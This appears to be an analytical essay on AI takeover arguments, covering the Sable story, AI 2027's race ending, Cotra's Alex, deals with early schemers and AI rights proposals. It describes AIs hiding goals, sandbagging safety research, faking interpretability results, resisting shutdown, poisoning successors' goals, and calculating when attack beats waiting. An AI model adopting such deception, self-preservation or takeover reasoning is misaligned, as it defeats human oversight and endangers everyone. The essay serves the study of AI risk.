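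The middle of the book tells a story about how this could happen. A company called Galvanic trains a reasoning model called Sable and sets it to work on a large collection of math problems. Sable thinks in strings of numbers instead of words. AI in Context, which made a video version of the story, counts this in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* among the abilities that the strongest models lacked at the time but could plausibly gain within a few years.

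Sable develops aims of its own and hides them from Galvanic. It gets copies of itself out of the company's control, then acquires money, computers and human helpers. But it is not yet a superintelligence, and it still depends on people to run the power plants and factories that keep it going. It causes a pandemic, which comes in waves. The survivors are short of workers, so they turn to AI and robots and help to build an economy that can run without them. Sable eventually becomes superintelligent and uses the Earth for its own purposes, and humanity dies out.

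Human permission matters a good deal for most of this story, and people give Sable much of its power. They install the robots willingly, though they would not have if they had known who caused the pandemic. This counts as a seizure because Sable deceived them, but it works only because they cooperate.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of the story. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The story could then have gone straight from the opening of its first chapter to the superintelligence of its last, skipping the period when Sable needs people. They consider this entirely plausible.

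They also do not offer the story as a prediction. They write in *Resources for Part II* that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, because many paths lead to the same outcome. For example, a beginner who plays the chess program Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing how. But that confidence is based on an enormous number of finished games, and no one has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity.

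### How easy a takeover would have to be

Carlsmith objects that a motive is not enough. In his 2021 report, he observed that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, but few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. They want the money in both cases, but it is much harder to get by founding a company.

Like the missing billion, the gaps in a grant of power show that a misaligned AI would gain from having control, but not that it would accept the downsides of a takeover. As with the older arguments that Carlsmith examined, we can readily infer seizure from motive only if takeover is very easy and possible by many routes. If the AI could easily lose, we would need to know how large the gaps were, how badly it wanted to avoid failure, and what it would refuse to do.

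Bensinger and colleagues think a superintelligence would have many routes to takeover. It could prepare several attempts at once, and only one would have to work. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, would give it an 89% chance overall. But real attempts would probably not be independent. If they all required the preparations to go unnoticed, and the chance of that were 30%, the overall chance of success could not exceed 30%. One failed attempt might also alert people to the other nine.

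Carlsmith also argues that what an AI can seize may be worth less than what people would give it. Data centers need electricity, spare parts and engineers. Suppose an attack would disrupt these so badly that control was worth only 0.5 to the company's AI, instead of 1. If the board's grant was worth 0.3, the AI would prefer to attack only if its chance of success was above 60%, compared with 30% if it could take everything intact. Some things also lose their value if an AI takes them by force. For example, an AI that wanted people to choose it freely could not get that by conquering them.

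The ability to build its own infrastructure would answer both of Carlsmith's points, because the AI would be more likely to win and could repair or replace whatever the fighting destroyed. This makes the claim about infrastructure the most important step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and one of the least certain. Bensinger and colleagues accept that thinking 10,000 times as fast would not speed up technology by the same factor, just as a car 100 times as fast would not let you do your shopping 100 times as fast. They expect a superintelligence to reduce the delays by testing less and choosing things it can build quickly, but nobody knows by how much. Until it had built that infrastructure, the AI would have to rely on what people had given it or what it could steal.

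Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize doubt that there is a sharp line between AIs that can resist human control and AIs that can't. They expect a long period in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare this to Microsoft, which nobody could easily switch off but which could not take over the world. They argue that people would have time during this period to notice problems and correct them, as they did with cars and planes.

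Microsoft also operates under limits like those on the power people might delegate to an AI. Governments can fine it or break it up, the law restricts what it may do with its money, competitors can overtake it, and its executives eventually hand their powers to successors. Microsoft doesn't try to take over the world to escape these limits, but it would almost certainly fail if it tried, and its employees would refuse to help. It is therefore a poor guide to how an AI with neither problem would behave.

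In an appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection about gradual progress with a story about hostile dragons. If you try to enslave the dragons, the adults will kill you whether they grew up quickly or slowly. Mechanize's essay dismisses this on the grounds that nobody knows anything about dragons. But the comparison does show what the two sides disagree about. Slow growth helps only if people use the time to change what the dragons want or to build something that can hold the adults, rather than just teaching the young ones better manners.

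### The summer of 2026

Mechanize's essay noted that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, although millions of people use them every day in unfamiliar situations. The essay appeared before the incidents of 2026 described in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). According to that account, agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, where they were much more active in June. In July they began to hack other companies. OpenAI did not disclose this until the end of July, and in August the events turned out to be much worse than the first announcements had implied.

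Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on their tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The agents argued among themselves, appointed leaders and set out to "systematically investigate their own mortality". So they took things that nobody had given them, and looked into their own possible shutdown, well before they could have built a factory. This doesn't show that they wanted to control the world, since cheating on a task is a much smaller aim.

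It also wasn't a treacherous turn, because the agents acted while OpenAI could still shut down the service involved and pause training, which it did. This supports Mechanize's expectation that there will be a period when AIs misbehave and people can respond. But the response came late, since the agents had been loose for weeks before they attacked other companies. We can also learn little from the incidents about patient AIs, because any AI waiting for a better opportunity would not have taken part.

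### Which gaps close as people delegate more

Of the limits on delegated power, people's ability to take it back is the one that delegation itself is most likely to remove, since an AI workforce like the one in Christiano's scenario could prevent them from changing course. But people who depend on AI may still be able to replace one model with another, unless the current model can stop them.

The danger from rivals could grow or shrink. Better AI makes it easier to build more AI, so the number of possible rivals may grow. But an AI that does most of a company's research also helps to build the company's next model. If people stopped checking that work, the AI might pass its own goals on to that model. The new model would then not be a rival, and the goals would survive the AI's replacement. Other companies' models could still be rivals.

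Delegating more to an AI does not by itself end the conflict over purposes. A board that lets an AI manage everything still wants profits, and a society that lets AIs run its farms still wants food. The invented figures below show how much this can matter. Control is again worth 1 and failure 0. The value of each grant is the share of all resources the AI manages, times the fraction of that share it may use for its own goal, times the chance that it keeps the grant for as long as it needs.

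| Grant | Share managed | Part usable for the AI's goal | Chance of keeping it | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Large | 80% | 10% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Complete and permanent | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Large, with closer goals | 80% | 75% | 50% | 0.30 |

An AI that permanently managed everything would still attack if its chance of success were above 10%, and managing everything would presumably put its chance well above that. A smaller, less secure grant of power is worth three times as much to an AI whose goals are closer to ours. The company's AI and its owners both want more hardware, so the gap may stay small for years and then widen once more hardware stops being profitable.

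Once people can no longer take back the power they gave an AI, it may not need to fight them to pursue its own goals. If it runs their farms, for example, it could stop growing their food and use the land for something else. This would be a seizure, because people handed over the farms in order to be fed and would want the land back. But the AI might only have to ignore its instructions, without stealing passwords or using force.

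The exception is a grant with no instructions, like the one Alexander would make to his "God". If people made such a grant to a misaligned AI by mistake, it would have nothing left to seize from them, though it might still have reason to seize what belonged to countries that refused to take part.

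## Whether an AI would settle for lawful power

An AI with goals unlike ours might also get what it wants by working, trading and making agreements. If the law let the company's AI earn wages, the AI could rent its own servers and run copies of itself on them. It would then have less reason to seize control, and nobody would have to give it final control.

### Barnett's case for compromise

Matthew Barnett thinks an AI coup is unnecessary. In the comments on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he argues that it would also usually be a bad plan. An AI could legally campaign for the right to own its labor, sell its services and buy "a gargantuan number of paperclips". Conquest would be much worse for the AI, because war destroys resources, the plan could leak while the AI was still looking for allies, and its enemies would probably shut it down if it lost. Barnett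 doesn't assume that AIs would be weak, stupid or especially moral. In Carlsmith's terms, he is arguing that the best benign alternative would be very good.

Barnett also doubts that AIs would all be on the same side. Any AI whose goals would suffer under the new ruler has a reason to resist, whether or not it cares about people. He therefore expects that people and AIs would fight on both sides of any war for control of the world, and that it would be hard to call the result an AI takeover. That conclusion seems hasty, because the people on the winning side might find afterward that their AI allies held nearly all the power.

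Barnett objects that if powerful agents with different values always had reason to conquer one another, there would have been far more attempts than there have been. He points out that almost nobody shares his exact values, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him.

Lawful success could give an AI less reason to seize power, because the more it owns, the less is left to take. Suppose one AI lawfully owns 99% of the world's wealth. Even if it were certain to win a war, a war that destroyed 2% of that wealth would leave it with 98% of the original total, so it would do better to leave people alone.

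### When fighting costs little

The same arithmetic can favor an attack. If the AI had a 99.9% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 0.5% of the world's wealth, attacking would give it an expected 99.4% of that wealth, more than the 99% it would have if it left people their last 1%. As an AI grows stronger, it has both less to gain and less to lose from war, and Barnett's conclusion holds only if the gains shrink faster.

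Erich Grunewald replied to Barnett that the same considerations applied to early humans and Neanderthals. Violence harmed the humans too, the Neanderthals had every reason to fight back, no single human was in charge, and humans probably often fought each other. The Neanderthals still died out, largely because of what humans did. Barnett answered that a more capable population sometimes displaces a weaker one, but not by default whenever their values differ. This is a fair answer, but he concedes a good deal, because displacement can be a serious risk without being the default outcome.

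AIs might protect human property out of self-interest. Each generation of AIs will eventually become obsolete, so each has some reason to oppose a rule that lets the strong take property from the obsolete. But AIs could adopt a rule that protects obsolete AIs and not people. States have often protected their own citizens' property while taking that of foreigners.

### A peaceful rise that nobody chose

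Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in the same discussion that Barnett's argument does little to reassure anyone who worries about peaceful takeover as well as violent takeover. Barnett replied that if AIs came to own almost everything by beating people "fair and square", the outcome would not be very bad in itself. He gave the example of silicon robots that behave and feel exactly as people do, and he sees no reason to mind if they lawfully acquired most of the world's wealth.

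Cotton-Barratt agreed that the robots should be free to get rich. He also thinks a future run largely by AIs could well be desirable, but that some of these futures would be better than others and people are responsible for which one they create. He compared this to looking after a nursery of babies who, according to an oracle, will grow up to be extremely influential. Their guardians should take more care than usual in raising them.

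He also worries that AIs that had peacefully become a lawful majority might decide that people were using too many resources. They could then reduce people's rights by legitimate means and cull their numbers, until a small population was left in something like a nature reserve. Barnett basically agreed that people should try to shape the outcome, and said he was not suggesting that anyone should be indifferent to it.

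Carlsmith would call a lawful rise of this kind a cooperative takeover. People would have approved thousands of sales, contracts and laws, but nobody would ever have asked them whether AIs should run the world, so it would not quite be a handover.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

AIs cannot yet earn or own anything in their own right, so Barnett's peaceful route would require new law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that such a law would make humans safer. They treat people and AIs as two players, each of whom can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is anything that stops the other player from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining an AI counts as one. In each cell below, the AI's payoff comes first.

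| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The payoffs here are invented, and only their order matters. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

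Salib and Goldstein think people would attack AIs because AIs are property. If an AI's goals overlap 40% with those of the company that owns it, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap 80%. The company benefits from the replacement, but the AI might retaliate against anyone it expected to side with the company. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

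One possible remedy is to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make them work, but would have to treat them somewhat better. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys with this right gets a payoff of 1,500, and people get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

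This peace is fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, so they need more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both. Every improvement in the AI's treatment would also leave people worse off, so the AI would have reason to doubt they would keep their word.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed, which corporations already have. A contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would not work, since no court would survive to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and both sides would gain.

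If an exchange is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack. Fines could also begin to deter AIs, because they would have something to lose.

### What the game leaves out

Salib and Goldstein's calculation leaves out the chance that trade will end early. They write that taking account of impatience would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but this is true only up to a point. If every exchange has a 0.1% chance of being the last, an AI can expect to earn only 3,000 from trade, however long it plans to continue. The chance must be below 0.06% for trade to be worth more than 5,000. That limit is equivalent to a yearly risk of about 20% for an AI that trades once a day, or about 3% for one that trades once a week. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might still prefer to attack.

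Trade also does not remove the danger that each side attacks out of fear. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side. If the AI is sure that people will trade, it does best to trade too. If it is sure that they will attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by trading, as before. It prefers trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. Salib and Goldstein suggest that law can help both sides know what to expect, but a law that people could repeal next year would be less reassuring.

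*From Conflict to Coexistence* objects that Salib and Goldstein's game between a united humanity and a single AI simplifies a complex situation. This matters when comparing the game with Barnett's argument, which relies on AIs having different goals and getting in one another's way. With many players, a single company that broke its contracts could also make every AI expect an attack.

The rights they propose may not satisfy every AI. Their proposal would deny AIs the right to improve themselves, to have privacy or to copy themselves without oversight, because each could make people less safe. The company's AI wanted its own servers only to fill them with copies of itself, and it could own the servers and still not be allowed to do that.

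People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human labor could stay valuable even if AIs became better at every job. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for something else.

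This works because people can work without chips. But they do need energy, and if the AI were short of energy instead, it would have no reason to use any to keep people alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply. The company's AI needs both chips and electricity, so a fall in chip prices could be enough to move it from the first situation to the second.

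Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. One review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in any of these cases could do everything the other did, at lower cost and in any quantity. The evidence is most relevant to AIs of roughly human ability, which are the ones they mainly have in mind.

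### Making cooperation worth more

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, asked when an AI would cooperate and when it would rebel. The title refers to Steve Omohundro's version of the argument that power helps with almost any goal. Shulman proposed that the likelihood of aggression depends mainly on how the value of cooperating compares with the values of successful and failed aggression, a comparison that Carlsmith later set out in more detail.

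Shulman suggested that if people cannot make AIs reliably safe, they could still reduce the risk by building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy. They could also credibly commit to making cooperation nearly as rewarding for the AIs as a successful rebellion.

Whether an AI would settle for lawful power depends on how much it trusts people's promises and how much it wants. Suppose an AI wants seventeen tungsten cubes on the moon, and that control is worth 1 to it and failure 0. If people promise to build the cubes and the AI is 95% sure that they will, it should rebel only if its chance of success is above 95%. If it is only 30% sure, any chance above 30% is enough, although the cubes would cost people the same. An AI that values every additional resource equally would have to be offered 95% of everything to be deterred as strongly as in the first case, even if it fully believed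 the promise.

### Deals with early AIs

*Making deals with early schemers*, published by the safety organization Redwood Research, is a more specific plan. It covers AIs that hide their misalignment and work against their developers, but are built too early to have even a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. A deal is most useful with an AI that is sabotaging safety work and would stop in exchange for something it wants. People must be able to provide that thing without giving up much or doing anything they find abhorrent.

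The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop the sabotage, report any security holes it knew of and give honest research advice. In return, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. The AI could spend some of the money once people had checked part of its work. The trustees would invest most of the money until the world was stable and people had better tools for examining the AI's motives. Investigators could then use stored records to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

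Such deals could work even with an AI that values each additional unit of resources equally. Suppose people have a 60% chance of keeping control of the future without the AI's help and an 80% chance with it. By accepting a deal, the AI would give up a 1% chance of taking everything, and people would give it a share of the resources only if they kept control. People would gain by offering any share below 25%, and an AI that fully trusted them would accept any share above 1.25%.

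The less the AI trusts people to keep their promise, the larger the share it needs to be offered. If it thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that people will keep it, it needs more than 5%. If it thinks the chance is below one in twenty, no share that people would be willing to offer is enough. People can't always solve this by offering more, since an implausibly generous offer may look like a lie.

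The AI would have good reasons to doubt that people would keep a deal. It cannot sue, because it is not a legal person. Developers routinely tell AIs false things in tests, and some train them to believe falsehoods. Negotiating is also riskier for the AI, which may by default forget the conversation while the company remembers it. An AI that admitted to being misaligned might be retrained instead of paid. The Redwood essay suggests promising compensation for such an admission, and reserving a special marker for prompts in which nobody is lying to the AI. But a company would have to keep that rule even when a lie would be very useful.

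People would have reasons for doubt too. They cannot easily check whether an AI is holding back its best ideas, or whether it will attempt a takeover next year. A deal made in one conversation may have no effect in the next, unless the developers train the AI on documents about it. Some AIs might also claim to be scheming when they aren't, so the essay suggests paying only those that were scheming and can help.

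### The commitment problem

Two sides can want peace and still fight because neither can guarantee what it will do later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it is worst when power is shifting. The AI in the earlier illustration has a 20% chance of winning today and a 95% chance in five years. Suppose each side would lose a tenth of everything at stake by going to war. If they fought today, people could expect 80% minus 10%, or 70%. In five years, the AI could expect 85% from fighting, so any agreement it would accept then would leave people with at most 15%.

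Even if the AI sincerely promised to leave people more, the promise would not bind it once it was stronger. So people have reason to attack now, unless the years of peace are worth a great deal to them. Salib and Goldstein call this the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power.

The AI can follow the same reasoning. It would much rather wait five years, but if it expects people to attack first, it may have to act with a 20% chance of success. Or it may try to look weaker than it is, so that people see no need to attack.

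Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the trap because it makes both sides richer. But the payoffs in their game are the same in every exchange, whereas a stronger AI would gain more from attacking and might need human work less. They note that cooperation is stable in their game only if there is no fixed last exchange. If both sides knew when trade would stop being worthwhile, the AI would plan to attack at that point. People would then have reason to attack just before the AI did, the AI would have reason to attack just before that, and so on back to the present.

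People could try to slow the shift in power, which is one reason Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to improve themselves. But at present, developers are the ones making AIs stronger, mostly by replacing them with better models. Even an AI that would have kept its promise indefinitely could not bind its successor, which would be more powerful and might have different goals.

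## Power that is given first and seized later

An AI that doubts people's promises can still accept whatever they offer and fight only once it can no longer lose. In many of the most detailed takeover scenarios, people hand over most of the power for reasons that seem good at the time, as they do when they install Sable's robots, and the AI takes the rest when resistance is hopeless.

### The race ending of AI 2027

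*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of this kind. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander, who later defended handover, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They set the story in 2027 because they thought it the most likely year for AI to reach human level, although their median guesses ran from 2028 to 2035. People lose control in the "race" ending, which the group wrote first and based on what seemed most plausible to them, and stay in control in the alternative "slowdown" ending.

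The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any person, and 300,000 copies of it think roughly 50 times as fast as people. OpenBrain lets Agent-4 run much of the company's daily work. The company also puts Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity, because the model is a superhuman hacker and China has already stolen an earlier model.

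Agent-4 wants to keep doing AI research, to gain knowledge and influence, and to avoid being shut down. It hides these goals by deliberately doing poor work on the small part of safety research that might expose them. It also plans to give the next model, Agent-5, goals that serve its own. It doesn't try to escape from its data center. Kokotajlo and colleagues think escape would usually be a bad move for such an AI because somebody would eventually notice. They think an AI that stays and seems trustworthy gets to design its successor.

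OpenBrain partly catches Agent-4. When researchers add random noise to its network, it gets better at some safety tasks, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Using tools that read its internal activity, they also find it thinking about deception and takeover when its work gives it no reason to. In October a whistleblower leaks these findings, and government officials join company executives on an oversight committee. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. Some quick retraining makes the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 continues building Agent-5, the job it most needs to keep.

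Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. It can do most of this work in the open, because research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks much like research on making it loyal to people. In November, OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more freedom to improve power plants and data centers, develop products, lobby the government and help the military against China. Agent-5 wins this trust partly by supplying a tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

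By December, members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals consult Agent-5, most of them for hours a day. It slants its advice and trades favors among them. It mostly obeys the rules, though it might blackmail a stubborn official if it were extremely sure nobody would find out.

By mid-2028, Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power. It still needs permission for major decisions, but officials almost always give it. It has also secretly made a deal with DeepCent's AI, which is misaligned too. Each AI warns its own country's military about the terrifying weapons the other country is building, and the generals overcome their reluctance to let AI act without human approval. Both governments create special economic zones in which AI plans everything and few regulations apply. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, which are making a million robots a month by the end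 of the year.

In 2029 the two countries agree to stop the arms race. At the AIs' suggestion, they replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. People install it themselves, with a ceremony, believing it will help both nations flourish, but it actually serves the goals of the AIs that designed it.

Early in 2030, Consensus-1 gets permission to expand into areas where people live. It builds around them for about three months. Then it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and its drones kill the survivors. The AI takes people's lives and their remaining land by force, but people had already given it the factories, the computers and the armies.

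Not all of those earlier transfers were gifts. If getting power by lying counts as seizing it, Agent-5 was seizing power from November 2027 at the latest. It is harder to say how much the lies mattered. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist, since many important people already wanted to believe it was safe. But in October, the committee had only circumstantial evidence, and two changed votes would have stopped Agent-4. Clear evidence could easily have changed them, so the hiding probably mattered a great deal.

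### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's earlier essay, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a takeover. That point may come years before the day when AIs openly rule the world, which is the date forecasters tend to focus on.

He gave three examples. In one, a company keeps a superhuman AI safely confined, but nobody knows how to align it, and competitors who don't believe in the danger will soon release their own. In another, weaker AIs have spread through the economy and make so much money that politicians will not restrict them. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but has poisoned public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. No AI in these examples has attacked anyone, and only the first involves a superhuman one.

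In the race ending, people have several chances to stop the AI before they reach that point.

| Time | What people could still do | Why they did not |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Shelve Agent-4, bring back the weaker Agent-3 and use it to design a more transparent model | The evidence was circumstantial, and China was close behind |
| November 2027 | Accept China's offer of a treaty to pause | The President thought America was winning |
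| December 2027 | Shut Agent-5 down, by force if necessary | Agent-5 had given them no clear reason to |
| 2028 | Refuse what Agent-5 recommends | Agent-5 advises the people who would have to refuse, and has subverted the monitoring |
| 2029 and 2030 | Nothing likely to work | AIs control the armies and have captured the political institutions |

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, December 2027 is probably the last month when people have any plausible chance of keeping control. Agent-5 could perhaps carry out a coup then, but it prefers to wait because people could still shut it down. The AI doesn't start killing people until two and a half years later. In the meantime, people enjoy cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, and they trust the AI more with every week that passes without treachery.

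The last step can therefore be the most violent without deciding the outcome. Suppose people have a 60% chance of keeping control just before the October vote, 25% just after it, 5% at the end of the year and none by the middle of 2028. These figures are invented, but with any similar ones, the vote lowers that chance far more than the attack does, because the chance is already gone by the time of the attack.

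The point of no return also depends on whose options we consider. Kokotajlo originally defined it as the day people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. OpenBrain's safety team has almost no options left after losing the vote in October, but the President could still sign a treaty in November and officials could still order a shutdown in December. Kokotajlo also accepts that people may lose influence gradually over years, and that this may already have begun. In that case, "point of no return" is a convenient label for when their remaining chance becomes too small to matter.

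It covers only whether people can prevent a takeover. Most people would care at least as much about whether the AI then lets them live, and in this story that isn't decided until 2030.

### Cotra's scenario from 2022

Three years before *AI 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described a simpler version in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. In Cotra's scenario, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. People rate much of its work, and training rewards whatever they rate highly. Alex learns that it can sometimes score better by telling its raters what they want to hear or by hiding a problem they would not notice. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", and Alex passes every safety test as part of it.

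Magma then gives hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex access to the internet and sets them to work on chips, robots and AI, because Alex seems safe and the research is valuable. The research pays for more copies and makes each copy more capable. Soon Magma's staff can see whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off, but they can follow little else, like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. Eventually Alex launches a coup and takes control of its own rewards, either by seizing the data center where Magma records them or by coercing the people who set them.

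In Cotra's scenario, the company Magma can easily shut down its AI, Alex, or go back to an older version while Alex is in the lab. This gets steadily harder after deployment. Even a failed attempt to seize power may not help people much, because Magma's obvious response is to punish the behavior in training, and Alex may learn from this to be more patient. Cotra thought the first undeniable evidence might come only months before a takeover attempt, or after it.

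Cotra thought a takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead with only the most basic precautions and this kind of training kept working. She assumed the racing and the minimal precautions as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed in them. She also thought the division between lab and deployment was unrealistic, and expected companies to keep training models that were already at work in the world. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, which fits that expectation better than it fits the story. OpenAI's pause in training also went further than Magma's response.

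### The misalignment cycle

When people give power to a role, a new model that takes over the role inherits the power and the old model loses it. Agent-4 avoids that loss by giving its successor the same goals. Pistillo and colleagues call the general pattern a "misalignment cycle". A company unknowingly trusts its AI research to a misaligned AI, which influences the training of the next model so that it is misaligned in a similar way, and sabotages the tests that might have revealed this. The company then puts the new, more capable model to work on research, where it can do the same with its own successor.

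People meanwhile understand less and less of what the AI is doing. Once agents choose the research questions as well as answer them, people may no longer know what goals the research serves. Pistillo and colleagues think the danger could begin with today's agents, even without an explosion in the pace of AI progress.

A misalignment cycle would greatly change the AI's choice between attacking and waiting. In the earlier illustration, an AI with a 50% risk of replacement each year did best to attack at once, with a 20% chance of success. Suppose instead that each time it is replaced, there is an 80% chance that it has already passed its goals on to the new model. The yearly risk to its goals is then only 10% (20% of 50%), so it does best to wait five years, which raises its overall chance of gaining control to 56%. Frequent replacement would no longer push the AI to act early, and each new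 model would inherit whatever power people had granted the last one.

This assumes that trying to influence the next model doesn't expose the AI, and that it can succeed where its own developers failed. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-4 succeeds because it has 300,000 fast copies, while OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers with access to the model. Agent-4 can also try designs that contain copies of itself. Such success is plausible for an AI that is superhuman at research, but much less so for one that is slightly worse than its developers. They also list the difficulty of aligning a successor as a reason a misaligned AI might try to escape after all. If Agent-4 had found the problem too hard, it might have seized power early in the story instead of late.

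The goals also have to survive more than one transfer. In the race ending, they pass from Agent-4 to Agent-5 and then to Consensus-1, which also has to satisfy a Chinese AI. If each transfer had an independent 80% chance of preserving the goals, they would survive both only 64% of the time.

The evidence that people might fail to notice a misaligned successor is stronger than the evidence that an AI could create one on purpose. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. But because people gave those models their goals and did not have to hide their work, the result does not show that an AI could do the same in secret.

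### Why the AI strikes at all

By 2030, people pose little threat to Consensus-1. They cannot take back the power they have given it, it has no rival, and nobody is about to replace it. The only gap that remains from an ordinary grant of power is the conflict over purposes, because people still want land, air and food.

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, the AI attacks because it finds the remaining people "too much of an impediment" after the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean. In a later interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo says he expects human extinction by default because a superintelligence could pursue its goals better without us, not because it would hate us.

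A misaligned AI might not do much better without us. Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. Since most of the resources it could eventually use are in space, he estimates that it would lose well under a billionth of the total. Kokotajlo and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why Agent-5 is so patient in 2027. If it started colonizing space a few years late, it would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually have. An AI that can wait years for safety's sake could also leave people some room without losing much.

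So the attack depends on how much the AI cares about people. If it places no value on their lives, it has reason to kill them for even a billionth of its resources, provided that killing them is easy and safe. If it values their survival at a millionth of everything it could have, it should spare them. Kokotajlo and colleagues portray Agent-4 as having almost no concern for people, but they say in a note that they are uncertain about this and that some concern is "quite plausible".

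Greenblatt thinks an AI that had taken over would probably have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cared a little or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, might reward it. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. A commenter on his notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. Neither had much more than intuition to base these numbers on. An AI with a small motive to save people also might not do so in a form they would welcome. Greenblatt notes that storing brain scans would take fewer resources than keeping people alive, and Consensus-1 scans its victims' brains for "future study or revival".

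Fear of resistance could be another reason to strike. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin argues against Greenblatt that people would fight back, so they are unlikely to die passively as industry expands around them. He expects either relatively few deaths or complete extinction. Greenblatt likewise thinks weaker AIs would be more likely to kill many people, because they would need to in order to win or keep power. This is a better reason to attack in 2027 than in 2030, when, in the story, most people would not resist even if the AIs turned on them.

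*AI 2027* argues in detail that people would give an AI power and that the AI would wait before attacking, but it largely assumes the final attack. The attack follows because *AI 2027* gives Agent-4 a goal that always benefits from more resources and makes it almost completely indifferent to people. If Agent-4 were slightly kinder, everything up to 2029 could happen as written, and people would survive without regaining control.

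Cotra does argue for a seizure, but Alex attacks to get control, whereas Consensus-1 attacks long after it has control. She argues that people can improve Alex only by giving more reward for better work, so Alex cannot always have the maximum reward while they set the rewards. As Alex grows stronger and people understand less, a coup eventually offers more expected reward than obedience. If Alex has come to want something other than reward, it would probably still do better by stopping people from using rewards to reshape it for their own purposes.

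Cotra considers whether moral rules might hold Alex back, as they hold back most ambitious people. She replies that people under the near-absolute control of a group with different values would not have to be psychopaths to rebel. That is a reason to expect a rebellion, but it gives Alex much less reason to harm people once they can no longer interfere.

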